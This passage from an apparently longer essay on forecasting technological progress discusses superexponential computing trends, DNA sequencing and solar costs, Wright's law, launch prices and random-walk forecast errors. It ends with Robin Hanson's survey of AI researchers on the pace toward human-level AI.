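Nordhaus described a sharp break between two fairly steady trends, but computing might instead have accelerated gradually. In 2011, Béla Nagy and colleagues tested this in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, using six of Koh and Magee's information series, three in absolute terms and three per dollar. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century, and all six include only record-setting machines.

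They fitted the curve

ln y = (1/λ) × ln(1 + λ(α + βt))

where y is performance, t is time, and α, β and λ are constants estimated from the data. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, growth is faster than exponential, and the doubling time changes by λ × ln 2 each year. With a λ of −0.1, for example, the doubling time shortens by about 25 days every year. A technology that started with a doubling time of six years would have one of two and a half years after half a century.

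λ was negative in all six series, by more than chance could plausibly explain. Nagy and colleagues also allowed for the fact that a machine above the trend is likely to be followed by others above it, which Koh and Magee's simpler method did not. So this is better evidence than the high R² values reported for steady exponentials, because the test asks directly whether the rate changed.

The test gives much weaker evidence about how the trend changed. Two exponentials joined at a break also fit all six series significantly better than one, and on a measure that penalises extra parameters they beat the smooth curve in five of the six, but the differences were too small to choose between the two models. Unlike Nordhaus, Nagy and colleagues do not treat the breaks as technological revolutions, and they warn that a model with two trends is likely to forecast poorly. Nothing in such a model rules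 out another change in the trend.

The smooth curve's doubling time also keeps shrinking until it reaches zero, at which point performance would be infinite. In the example above, this would happen after about 87 years. Infinite performance is physically impossible, so the curve must fail at some point even if it describes the past perfectly. The underlying data, published in 2006, end before the slowdown that AI Impacts and Coyle and Hampton later found in the decline of computing costs.

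The result need not conflict with Singh and colleagues' view that individual technologies improve at constant rates. Each of the six series covers several methods, such as punched cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks and optical disks for storage, and a function speeds up when a faster-improving method overtakes the established one. Suppose an established method improves by 3% a year and a new one starts out a hundred times worse but improves by 30% a year. The new method overtakes the old one after about twenty years, and the function then improves by 30% a year, although neither method has sped up.

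### New machines for DNA sequencing

DNA sequencing is a more recent case of replacement, with much better data. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked sequencing costs at the laboratories it funds. Its figures come from machines using a method Frederick Sanger developed in the 1970s until October 2007, and from January 2008 onward they come from second-generation machines, which read millions of short DNA fragments at the same time.

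The figures in the table come from Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. A megabase is a million bases, the chemical letters of DNA.

| Date | Cost per megabase | Yearly fall since previous row | Cost per human genome | Yearly fall since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $5,292 | | $95.3 million | |
| October 2007 | $397 | 35% | $7.1 million | 35% |
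| October 2011 | $0.09 | 88% | $7,743 | 82% |
| May 2022 | $0.006 | 23% | $562 | 22% |

The cost of sequencing a megabase halved about every 20 months before the change of machines, every four months for the next four years, and about every 32 months after 2011. If the trend from 2001 to 2007 had continued, a megabase would have cost about 80 cents in May 2022, some 130 times the actual cost. A burst of improvement can therefore leave a technology ahead of its old trend for years, even if it then improves more slowly than before.

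Between October 2007 and October 2011, the cost per megabase (a million letters of DNA) fell about 4,400-fold, but the cost per genome fell only about 920-fold. The difference arose because second-generation machines read shorter fragments, which are harder to place correctly. NHGRI therefore assumes that these machines must read each part of a genome 30 times on average, compared with six times for the older ones. The cost per genome is usually the better measure, since few people want disconnected pieces of sequence.

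Even that figure is an estimate. For most of the period, the laboratories were not sequencing whole human genomes to this standard, so NHGRI calculated what one would have cost from the cost of their other work. Its estimate for October 2005 was $13.8 million. The dog genome, which is of similar size, cost about $30 million to sequence in a project published that year, but the project had started when prices were higher, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. NHGRI also leaves out the cost of developing new techniques and of most of the analysis after a machine has read the DNA.

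The drop at the start of 2008 looks more sudden than the underlying progress was. The cost per megabase fell from $397 to $15 between October 2007 and April 2008 because NHGRI switched its cost series to the new machines. Companies had begun selling such machines in 2005 and had been improving them since. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) notes that the figures are not adjusted for inflation, but this hardly matters, because US prices rose by only about two thirds while the cost per megabase fell more than 800,000-fold.

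DNA sequencing, like computing in the 1940s, sped up because a new method replaced the old one. Sequencing was only about thirty years old at the time, counting from Sanger's method. A replacement can come at any age, so this mechanism doesn't make faster improvement more likely in the second half-century than in the first.

### Wright's law

Technologies can also speed up without a change of method if people start making many more of them. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a regular percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law extends this to costs in general:

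c = a × Q^(−b)

Q is the number of units ever made, c is the cost of a unit at that point, a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly the cost falls as production grows. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If costs fall by 20% with each doubling, 2^(−b) is 0.8, so b is −ln 0.8 / ln 2, or about 0.32.

We can turn this into a yearly rate. If Q grows by a fraction g in a year, then

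cost next year ÷ cost this year = (1 + g)^(−b)

If b is 0.32 and cumulative production grows by 10% a year, the ratio is 1.1^(−0.32), or 0.97, so costs fall by 3% a year. If cumulative production grows by 30% a year, the ratio is 0.92 and costs fall by 8% a year. In continuous terms, the k for cost is b times the k for cumulative production.

Under Wright's law, costs fall faster only when the growth rate of cumulative production rises. Making more units each year is not enough by itself. If a factory makes the same number of units every year, then after ten years another year's output adds 10% to the total and cuts costs by 3%. After fifty years, it adds only 2% and cuts costs by 0.6%. An old technology with steady sales will therefore improve more and more slowly. Old technologies that hardly anybody has bought yet are the most likely to speed up late, because a surge in sales can double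 their small cumulative total many times.

We can use the sequencing data to test roughly how much this mechanism can explain. NHGRI also tracked its laboratories' cumulative output in megabases, which lets us calculate the value of b that would make Wright's law fit each period.

| Period | Growth in cumulative output | Fall in cost per megabase | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | 35-fold | 13-fold | 0.73 |
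| October 2007 to October 2011 | 871-fold | about 4,400-fold | 1.24 |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | 41-fold | 15-fold | 0.73 |

Costs fell by about 40% with each doubling of output before and after the change of machines, and by nearly 60% during it. Output also grew faster in those four years, but if costs had kept falling by 40% per doubling (b = 0.73), they would have fallen only about 140-fold. The rest of the drop, a factor of about 30, would then be the effect of replacement. The exact numbers are uncertain because the output data cover only laboratories that NHGRI funded, and the rates before and after the change probably match so closely by chance. Cheaper sequencing also led laboratories to do more of it, so falling costs caused some of the growth in output.

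A related problem affects nearly every test of Wright's law. When production grows at a steady exponential rate, the law predicts a steady exponential fall in costs, the same pattern that a trend depending only on time would produce. MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* quotes Erin Baker, an engineering professor not involved in the research, on the "surprising and useful" finding that Wright's law and Moore's law fit past data equally well. Yet the two laws have very different implications for anyone who hopes to speed up a technology's progress by buying more of it.

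### Solar cells before and after 2004

Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, so solar power's second half-century began in 2004. The table gives approximate prices per watt of capacity in 2019 dollars. The first figure is for individual cells, and the others are for finished panels (modules).

| Year | Price per watt | Yearly fall since previous row |
|---|---|---|
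| 1956 | $1,900 | |
| 1976 | $106 | 13% |
| 1994 | $7.50 | 14% |
| 2004 | $4.50 | 5% |
| 2014 | $0.70 | 17% |
| 2019 | $0.38 | 11% |

Solar prices fell by about 5% a year in the decade before 2004 and by 17% a year in the decade after it, so k more than tripled. The difference is much smaller over the longer periods. Prices fell by about 12% a year from 1956 to 2004 and by 15% a year from 2004 to 2019, so k was 1.3 times as high in the later period. Solar power improved faster in its second half-century, but the speed-up looks dramatic mainly because progress was unusually slow in the 1990s.

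Growth in production explains a good part of the speed-up in solar power. The world had installed roughly half a gigawatt of solar panels by 1994, 4 gigawatts by 2004 and 180 gigawatts by 2014. The total grew by about 23% a year in the first decade and 46% a year in the second. A German law passed in 2000 and strengthened in 2004 guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity, and Chinese manufacturers built large factories to meet the demand.

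With a b of 0.32, Wright's law gives a yearly price fall of 6.5% for 1994 to 2004, close to the actual 5%. For 2004 to 2014 it gives 11.5%, but the actual fall was 17%. So faster growth in production could account for about two thirds of the fall in the second decade, measured on a logarithmic scale. Something else must have caused the rest, or b must have risen.

Part of the explanation is that solar panel prices can change independently of production costs. A shortage of purified silicon kept prices roughly level between 2004 and 2008 while production soared. New silicon plants then ended the shortage, and manufacturers with too much capacity cut their profit margins. By 2024, overcapacity in China had pushed factory prices down to around 10 cents per watt, and many manufacturers were losing money. Some of the recent fall in prices could reverse without the technology getting any worse.

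Most solar panels sold today still use silicon cells, and engineers have improved their design without replacing the basic method. Solar power is therefore a good example of a single method improving faster after its first fifty years. Lienhard's claim that an established technology keeps its original rate of improvement fits solar power poorly, both in the 1990s, when improvement was slow, and afterwards.

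### Does production drive costs down?

Governments that subsidised solar panels hoped that more production would make them cheaper. But the data above would look much the same if panels had become cheaper for other reasons and people had bought more as a result. To separate the two explanations, we need a case in which demand rose sharply for reasons other than price.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used data on American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered aircraft and ships for the war and would have done so whether or not they were getting cheaper. Wartime data have a second advantage, according to the abstract of a seminar at INET Oxford, an economics research institute. In peacetime, production usually grows every year, so cumulative output and time increase together. Wartime production rose and then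 fell, which made it possible to estimate their effects on costs separately.

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) attributes falling costs in roughly equal measure to growing production experience and to technological progress from outside. Experience can reduce costs in ordinary ways. When orders surged, American war plants improved their production methods, contracted out more work and tried to reduce absenteeism.

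If the same even split held in other industries, raising production would still reduce costs, but by less than Wright's law suggests. The table uses the example of a technology whose cumulative production has grown by 30% a year while its cost has fallen by 8% a year. It shows how a change in production growth would affect cost, first if production explains the whole fall and then if production and time each explain half.

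| Growth in cumulative production | Yearly cost fall if production explains all of it | Yearly cost fall if production and time explain half each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| 30% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 60% | 14.0% | 11.1% |

In the second case, a boom in production speeds up progress less, and a slump slows it less. The solar figures do not fit this very well, since prices fell more in response to the boom after 2004 than even Wright's law predicts. But the silicon shortage and the later price war make solar prices hard to interpret.

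The wartime split also may not hold elsewhere. The war lasted only a few years, and factories were converting to mass production with techniques that car makers and others already knew. "Time" in such a study includes everything that reduced costs without depending on a product's own output, such as better machine tools and lessons from other factories. Some of that progress may have depended on the general surge in war production. The study is much better evidence that production has some causal effect on costs than that it accounts for exactly half of their decline.

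### Launching satellites

Satellite launch is the clearest case in which incentives mattered. The first launchers after Sputnik in 1957 could carry very little. America's Vanguard put a satellite of about 1.5 kilograms into orbit in 1958, at a cost on the order of a million dollars per kilogram. The cost per kilogram fell steeply over the next decade as governments built much bigger rockets. From about 1970 to 2000, it averaged around $18,500 to low orbit, with no clear downward trend.

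SpaceX first flew its Falcon 9 rocket in 2010, and by 2018 it advertised a launch for $62 million. Dividing this by the rocket's maximum load of 22.8 tonnes gives about $2,700 per kilogram, roughly a seventh of the earlier average. If the average stayed the same until 2007, fifty years after the first orbital launch, costs then fell by about 16% a year until 2018.

This calculation exaggerates the Falcon 9's price advantage. It divides the $62 million price of a launch after which SpaceX recovers the first stage by the rocket's maximum load, which it can carry only if it burns the fuel needed for landing. The older average also includes some very expensive rockets. In the 2000s Russia's Proton already cost around $5,000 per kilogram, so the lowest price on the market fell by about half. That is a clear improvement after a long standstill, but much smaller than a seven-fold drop.

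Launch costs first fell before SpaceX reused anything, though people often credit reusable rockets for cheaper launches. The 2010 version of the Falcon 9 already cost about $5,000 per kilogram. SpaceX first landed a booster after an orbital launch in December 2015 and first reused one in March 2017. Reuse then made launches much cheaper for SpaceX itself, but its advertised prices have hardly fallen since, probably because few competitors could undercut them.

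Reuse was also an old idea. The Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011, was mostly reusable, yet it cost several times as much per kilogram launched as the Saturn V rocket that had sent astronauts to the Moon. Crews had to inspect and repair each orbiter extensively between flights, so the fleet flew fewer than five times a year on average. In 2024, SpaceX launched its Falcon rockets about as many times as NASA had launched the Shuttle in thirty years. Reuse saves money only if a vehicle flies often and needs little work between flights, and frequent flights require many customers. SpaceX became its own biggest customer by launching thousands of satellites for its internet service, Starlink.

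Rocket companies' incentives changed before their technology did. The US government had usually paid for rockets under cost-plus contracts, which cover a company's expenses and add a fee, so the company gains little by spending less. In 2006 NASA agreed to pay SpaceX fixed amounts for reaching milestones toward delivering cargo to the space station, and SpaceX had to cover any overrun. NASA later estimated that developing the Falcon 9 in its traditional way would have cost about $4 billion, while SpaceX spent around $300 million.

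One company's success can't show that contracts were the main cause. Other companies have entered the launch business without lowering prices, and SpaceX may simply have had better engineers or a founder more willing to take risks. But physics clearly wasn't the reason costs had stayed flat for decades. The Falcon 9 burns kerosene with liquid oxygen, as American rockets did in the 1950s, so this is a case of one method improving faster in its second half-century. An engineer in 2000 who concluded from the flat trend that chemical rockets had reached their limit would have been wrong.

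Extrapolation would have been little help here, because a forecaster in 2000 would have had to foresee the new company and the new contracts. Supersonic airliners and processor clock speeds also stalled, but new companies could not so easily remove the causes. For example, a company that wanted to sell 30 GHz processors would still have had to remove the heat they produced.

### Electric motors in factories

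Some technologies appear to speed up without improving any faster. Inventors developed practical electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but according to Roots of Progress (2024), a publication about the history of technology, motors did not transform factory production until about fifty years later.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts connected the shaft to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor, which saved relatively little because the machines still had to stand in rows along the shaft. The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange the machines in the order in which materials moved through the factory. To do so, they had to redesign the building and buy new equipment.

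In the United States, electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in factories in 1899, more than half by 1919 and around 80% by 1929, a roughly 16-fold rise in thirty years. Their efficiency could not have risen nearly as much. Good industrial motors already turned more than 80% of their electricity into motion around 1900, so even a perfect motor would have been less than 1.25 times as efficient. Motors also became cheaper and lighter, but even with the same motors, a factory owner could still have gained a great deal by rearranging the machines.

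The steam engine spread just as slowly. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical one in 1712. According to Roots of Progress, factories didn't use steam widely until more than fifty years later, and it took about a hundred years to power ships and locomotives. But much of that delay did come from poor performance. Newcomen's engine could pump water but not smoothly turn a wheel, and it used so much coal that it made sense mainly at coal mines. James Watt and others had to improve the engine itself before most factories could use it.

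The two cases would look alike on a chart of adoption, because in both a machine had little effect on most industries for half a century and then spread quickly. A forecaster could reasonably have used such a chart to predict when factories would become more productive, but not to conclude that electric motors themselves had started to improve faster in the 1920s.

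## How far ahead a trend can be extrapolated

In 2001 chip engineers forecast processors several times faster than any on sale today, and an extrapolation made in 2000 would have missed the later fall in launch prices. People remember such cases because the forecasts failed, so they are poor evidence of how often trends continue. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested extrapolation more systematically. For every usable date in the cost records of dozens of technologies, they forecast later costs from the preceding few years, then compared these thousands of forecasts with the actual costs.

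### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond work with the natural logarithm of cost, because a steady percentage fall then becomes a steady yearly step. In their basic model,

this year's ln cost = last year's ln cost + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change (the drift), which is negative when costs fall. The shock is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation K, the technology's yearly volatility.

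Shocks have lasting effects in this model. If a shortage raises the price by 10% this year, the best forecast for every later year also rises by 10%. Someone who fits a straight line through the logarithms of all the prices would instead expect the price to return to the line.

To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes and extend that average from the latest cost. The changes in between cancel out, so the average depends only on the first and last costs in the period, and an unusual price in either year tilts the whole forecast. The expected squared error in ln cost, t years ahead, is

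K² × (t + t²/m)

The first term, t, comes from future shocks. Each year adds another K² to the expected squared error, however much past data there is. The second term, t²/m, comes from error in the estimated drift. The drift is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast error it causes grows in proportion to t, so the squared error grows with t². The two terms are equal when t equals m, so when a forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, error in the drift contributes more than future shocks do.

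Ten years ahead, the term in brackets is about 24 with seven years of data (roughly the length of the record for AI models' time horizons) and 12 with fifty years. The table uses a volatility of 0.15, Farmer and Lafond's estimate for solar panels. The typical error is one standard deviation, so if it is 2-fold, about two thirds of outcomes should fall between half and twice the forecast cost.

| Years ahead | Bracket, 7 years of data | Typical error | Bracket, 50 years of data | Typical error |
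|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2-fold | 1.0 | 1.2-fold |
| 10 | 24 | 2.1-fold | 12 | 1.7-fold |
| 20 | 77 | 3.7-fold | 28 | 2.2-fold |
| 50 | 407 | 21-fold | 100 | 4.5-fold |

A long record greatly improves a forecast of a technology's cost in fifty years, though it barely improves a forecast of next year's. Even if the underlying drift never changed, a forecast based on a technology's first half-century would be off by more than a factor of 19 at the end of its second about one time in twenty.

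Fast-improving technologies are harder to forecast. Across Farmer and Lafond's data, K (the standard deviation of yearly changes in ln cost) was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times k (the average yearly fall in ln cost). With seven years of data, the typical error in a ten-year forecast is about 1.2-fold when k is 0.03 and about 7-fold when k is 0.5. Farmer and Lafond had no prior reason to expect this pattern, but they suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

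### Six thousand forecasts of the past

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, including transistors and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by more than chance could easily explain. They based each forecast on five yearly changes, so that even short records would yield many tests. This allowed 8,212 forecasts, and they used the 6,391 that were for 20 years ahead or less.

The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond concluded that shocks are correlated, so an unusually good year tends to precede another good one. They let a share θ of each year's shock carry over into the next, and a θ of 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly every horizon from one year to twenty. In the solar example, this correction raises the typical error ten years ahead from 2.1-fold to 2.6-fold with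 seven years of data, and from 1.7-fold to 2-fold with fifty years.

They chose θ to produce this match, so it is less impressive than it looks. When they estimated θ directly from the cost records, it averaged only about 0.25, and the predicted errors were still too small at short horizons. But one value of θ had to fit all twenty horizons, and the spread of errors around the forecasts also had the predicted shape.

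Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more past data, at least up to 16 years. If trend rates changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. The forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to be somewhat higher than forecast, so if anything, improvement in these technologies slowed slightly.

However, there is little evidence on long-range forecasts. Only nine of the 53 records are long enough to test a forecast 20 years ahead, according to the formula for counting possible forecasts, and only one, for American milk, runs for more than 40 years. The milk record supplies a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts, though Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight made no qualitative difference. Many of the other records are for industrial chemicals and come from a book published in 1972.

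The choice of technologies may also make the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's complete record to decide whether it was improving, but a forecaster at the time would not have had the later data. They dropped nuclear power, whose costs rose, and the same rule could exclude a technology whose costs fell for a decade and then climbed back.

Newer solar panel prices provide a rough test of the corrected model. Panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013 (all prices here are in 2013 dollars). The model, fitted to 33 yearly changes, gives a median forecast of about 27 cents for 2024, with a 95% range from 6 cents to $1.25, roughly a twentyfold spread. Chinese factory prices in 2024 were around 8 cents, inside the range but close to the bottom.

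A forecast with a wide range can still help someone choose between technologies. Farmer and Lafond imagine a competitor that costs a third as much as solar panels and, on average, never gets cheaper. At solar's average rate of improvement, it would match the competitor's price after about 11 years. If the competitor's price does not fluctuate, solar has about a 78% chance of being cheaper after 20 years. Way (2022) applied probabilistic cost forecasts to the whole energy system and found that a rapid move away from fossil fuels would probably save trillions of dollars.

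### Forecasting from time or from production

A forecaster can also use Wright's law, which extrapolates cost from cumulative production instead of time. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. Wright's law produced the best forecasts, closely followed by a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. A formula that used only annual production did worse at short horizons. Another, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted the past well because it was flexible enough to follow noise, but it forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of the final ranking.

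"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" (2013) measured forecast error as the absolute difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. The square root of this error typically rose by about 0.025 for each additional year of the forecast horizon, so the error grew at an increasing rate. For example, using data up to 2009, the paper forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

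Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so knowing how erratic a technology's costs have been is more useful than choosing the best formula.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison between Wright's law and the time trend for 51 technologies, using the random-walk method. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though it had the large advantage of using actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

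The main reason is that cumulative production is much smoother than yearly production. If production grows by an average of g a year and its growth rate has a standard deviation of σ, then Lafond and colleagues show that the growth rate of cumulative production has a standard deviation of about

σ × √tanh(g/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which for small numbers is close to the number itself. With average growth of 10% a year and yearly swings of 10 percentage points, the swings in cumulative growth are only about 2 points. Cumulative production then rises almost as steadily as the calendar, so it adds little information. It would add more if a government suddenly doubled its orders, provided that production really does drive costs down. Lafond and colleagues also warn that their data came mostly from published studies of experience curves, which probably favour technologies that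 fit them.

### Models against experts

Many decisions rely on expert opinion instead of fitted trends. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews have found many expert forecasts inaccurate and seriously overconfident, with actual values too often falling outside the stated ranges.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked two kinds of forecasts against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies: expert forecasts from various past years and model forecasts based on Moore's law or Wright's law. The models' middle forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges captured those costs more often. In forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

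Yet every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Costs mostly fell faster than earlier trends implied, the opposite of the slight slowdown in Farmer and Lafond's longer forecasts. Meng and colleagues think widespread policies, along with social and market forces, had probably changed the energy sector as a whole. The six tests were not independent, however. One of the researchers cautions in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covers a single period and technologies whose costs are correlated.

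Experts may also avoid forecasts that sound extreme. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though this has happened with solar power.

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked a panel to score the list. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communications were right, a far higher share than in any other field. Albright argues that declining costs sustained the trends in computers and communications, because cheaper innovation let more people learn and contribute.

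Kay (1998) draws a similar contrast in *The future is not what it used to be*. Someone in 1966 who projected forward the historical pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyle would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the only field where they would have expected too little.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in those years had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific field made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. These results are not comparable with errors in cost forecasts, because most of the predictions were about whether something would exist at all, which depends on demand as well as technical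 progress.

### Ceilings that early data cannot reveal

Farmer and Lafond's formula assumes that the drift is constant. They point out that their records include several trend breaks, so the errors they measured already reflect breaks of the usual size and frequency. That is a fair defence for forecasts of up to 20 years, but the formula gives no warning of a large break. A forecast of processor clock speeds made with it in 2004, assuming the volatility typical of so fast a trend, would have put the chance of speeds as low as those of 2024 at roughly one in 500.

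A forecaster who expects a trend to level off can use a logistic curve instead:

P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

P is performance, L is its ceiling, r is the growth rate at the start, and t₀ is the year in which performance reaches half of the ceiling. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so

P(t) ≈ L × e^(−r·t₀) × e^(r·t)

Early data can therefore reveal r and the product L × e^(−r·t₀), but not L itself. A ceiling ten times as high gives almost the same early curve if the midpoint comes ln 10 / r years later. In the table, two technologies both start at 1 with an r of 0.10, but the first reaches its midpoint in year 69 and the second in year 92.

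| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 0.6% |
| 30 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 1.7% |
| 40 | 51.8 | 54.3 | 4.8% |
| 50 | 129 | 146 | 13% |
| 100 | 957 | 6,878 | about 7-fold |

Between years 40 and 50, the first technology grows at an average k of 0.091 and the second at 0.099. If random shocks move k by 0.10 in individual years, nobody could reliably detect that difference from ten years of data. Yet over the next fifty years, the first technology improves 7-fold and the second 47-fold. Their half-century acceleration ratios are 0.41 and 0.77.

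Both ratios are below 1, as they must be on any logistic curve, so a forecaster who chooses this curve rules out a late speed-up before looking at the data. The fitted ceiling can also be far too low, as Magee's was for chips. The ceiling can sometimes be calculated from physics, as it can for engine efficiency, but costs rarely have an equally clear limit.

### Steps instead of curves

Many technologies improve unevenly rather than along a steady exponential or an S-curve. In *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2010) extended their earlier work on uneven progress to 36 technologies in seven markets. Most of the technologies went through many periods without improvement, followed by large spurts. Sood and Tellis count a replacement as a separate technology if it relies on a different scientific principle.

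Gas-discharge lamps stagnated for years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a substantial improvement put gas-discharge lamps ahead again. A forecaster who had fitted an S-curve during the standstill would probably have mistaken the plateau for the technology's limit.

Steps also make short records misleading. Suppose a technology improves tenfold in one year out of every 20 and not at all in the others. Its long-run rate of improvement is 12% a year. But a forecaster who looks only at the last five yearly changes will see no improvement three quarters of the time and improvement of 58% a year the rest of the time. A forecast based on the first rate is too low, and one based on the second implies a hundredfold gain in ten years.

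In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) built a forecasting model in which technologies improve in steps separated by waits. They compared it with eight other models, using 25 technologies and a combined 804 years of data. Neither Moore's law nor Kryder's law, its counterpart for magnetic disks, held for every technology even within a single market. They also found that newer technologies improved faster than older ones. Technologies with long average waits continued to take large steps, so a long standstill is weak evidence that a technology will not improve further.

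Sood and Tellis's results seem to conflict with those of Farmer and Lafond, who found little sign of unusually large shocks. But Farmer and Lafond studied costs, usually averaged over a year and across an industry, while Sood and Tellis studied the technical performance that buyers in each market care about most. A better lamp can raise the performance record in a day, but the average cost of lamps falls gradually as factories adopt the new design. The random walk is probably a better guide to average costs than to performance records.

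### Allowing for a break

Before extrapolating a trend, a forecaster can state what has been driving it and what must continue for the trend to hold. The engineers' forecast of 10 GHz processors depended on supply voltages continuing to fall, so anyone who knew this could have abandoned the forecast when voltages stalled. Gambhir (2021) recommends asking whether a technology has reached a stage where its learning rate is different, and whether scarce materials or basic efficiency limits will stop its costs from falling.

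Dividing a cost into parts also helps, because the part that falls most slowly eventually makes up most of the total. Farmer and Lafond use coal power as an example. Fuel makes up about 40% of its cost, and the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Suppose everything except the fuel became 10% cheaper every year. The total cost would fall by 6% in the first year but by only about 1.5% a year after two decades, and it could never fall below 40% of its starting level unless plants became more efficient. A line fitted to the first few years would miss this slowdown, even though the trend in each part had not changed.

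Forecasts need a wider range because trends can break without a visible cause. If a cost has fallen for fifty years at an average log rate (k) of 0.10 a year, with a volatility of 0.10, Farmer and Lafond's corrected formula predicts that it will be 14% of today's level in twenty years, with a 95% range of 3% to 55%. If there is also a one-in-three chance that the trend breaks after ten years, with the decline then equally likely to stop or to double its pace, the range widens to between 2% and 83%.

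The one-in-three chance is a judgement. It is a little below the share of trends in AI Impacts' sample whose rate changed sharply, but that sample favoured erratic trends and includes records that cover centuries. The calculation also counts some breaks twice, because past breaks had already increased Farmer and Lafond's estimate of θ. The even split between stopping and doubling suits only a forecaster who has no idea which way a break would go. For coal power, the fixed cost of fuel would be a good reason to put most of the probability on a slowdown.

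## The dispute over AI's pace, from 1956 to the deep-learning years

Hanson's forecast for human-level AI extrapolates a trend without a performance metric. In 2012 nobody could measure how close AI was to human ability, so he asked researchers to estimate it and assumed the pace they reported would continue.

Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993. At a 2012 conference on probability in AI, he asked a few people with twenty years in the field what share of the distance from its starting point to human ability their subfield had covered in that time. They roughly agreed with his own guess of 5% to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. Until 2017 he asked other researchers he met at conferences and talks the same question. He asked about each subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can redefine a field to fit whatever went well.

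AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers. The last column extends each one at a constant pace, using the formula 20 / share − 20.

| Year | Respondent | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Conference attendees | Probability | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
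| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
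| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can follow | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

Boi Faltings also said that programs for constraint satisfaction, which look for solutions that obey a set of rules, had passed human level twenty years earlier. Kautz said they had been at human level then and had since passed it.

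At a pace of 5 to 10% of the way to human level every twenty years, the whole distance takes 200 to 400 years. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson therefore estimated that half of AI's subfields would need that long to reach human level, and that a broadly capable machine would probably need longer. AI Impacts calculated a median of 372 years from 2020 for his respondents, which is what an answer of 5% in 2012 implies.

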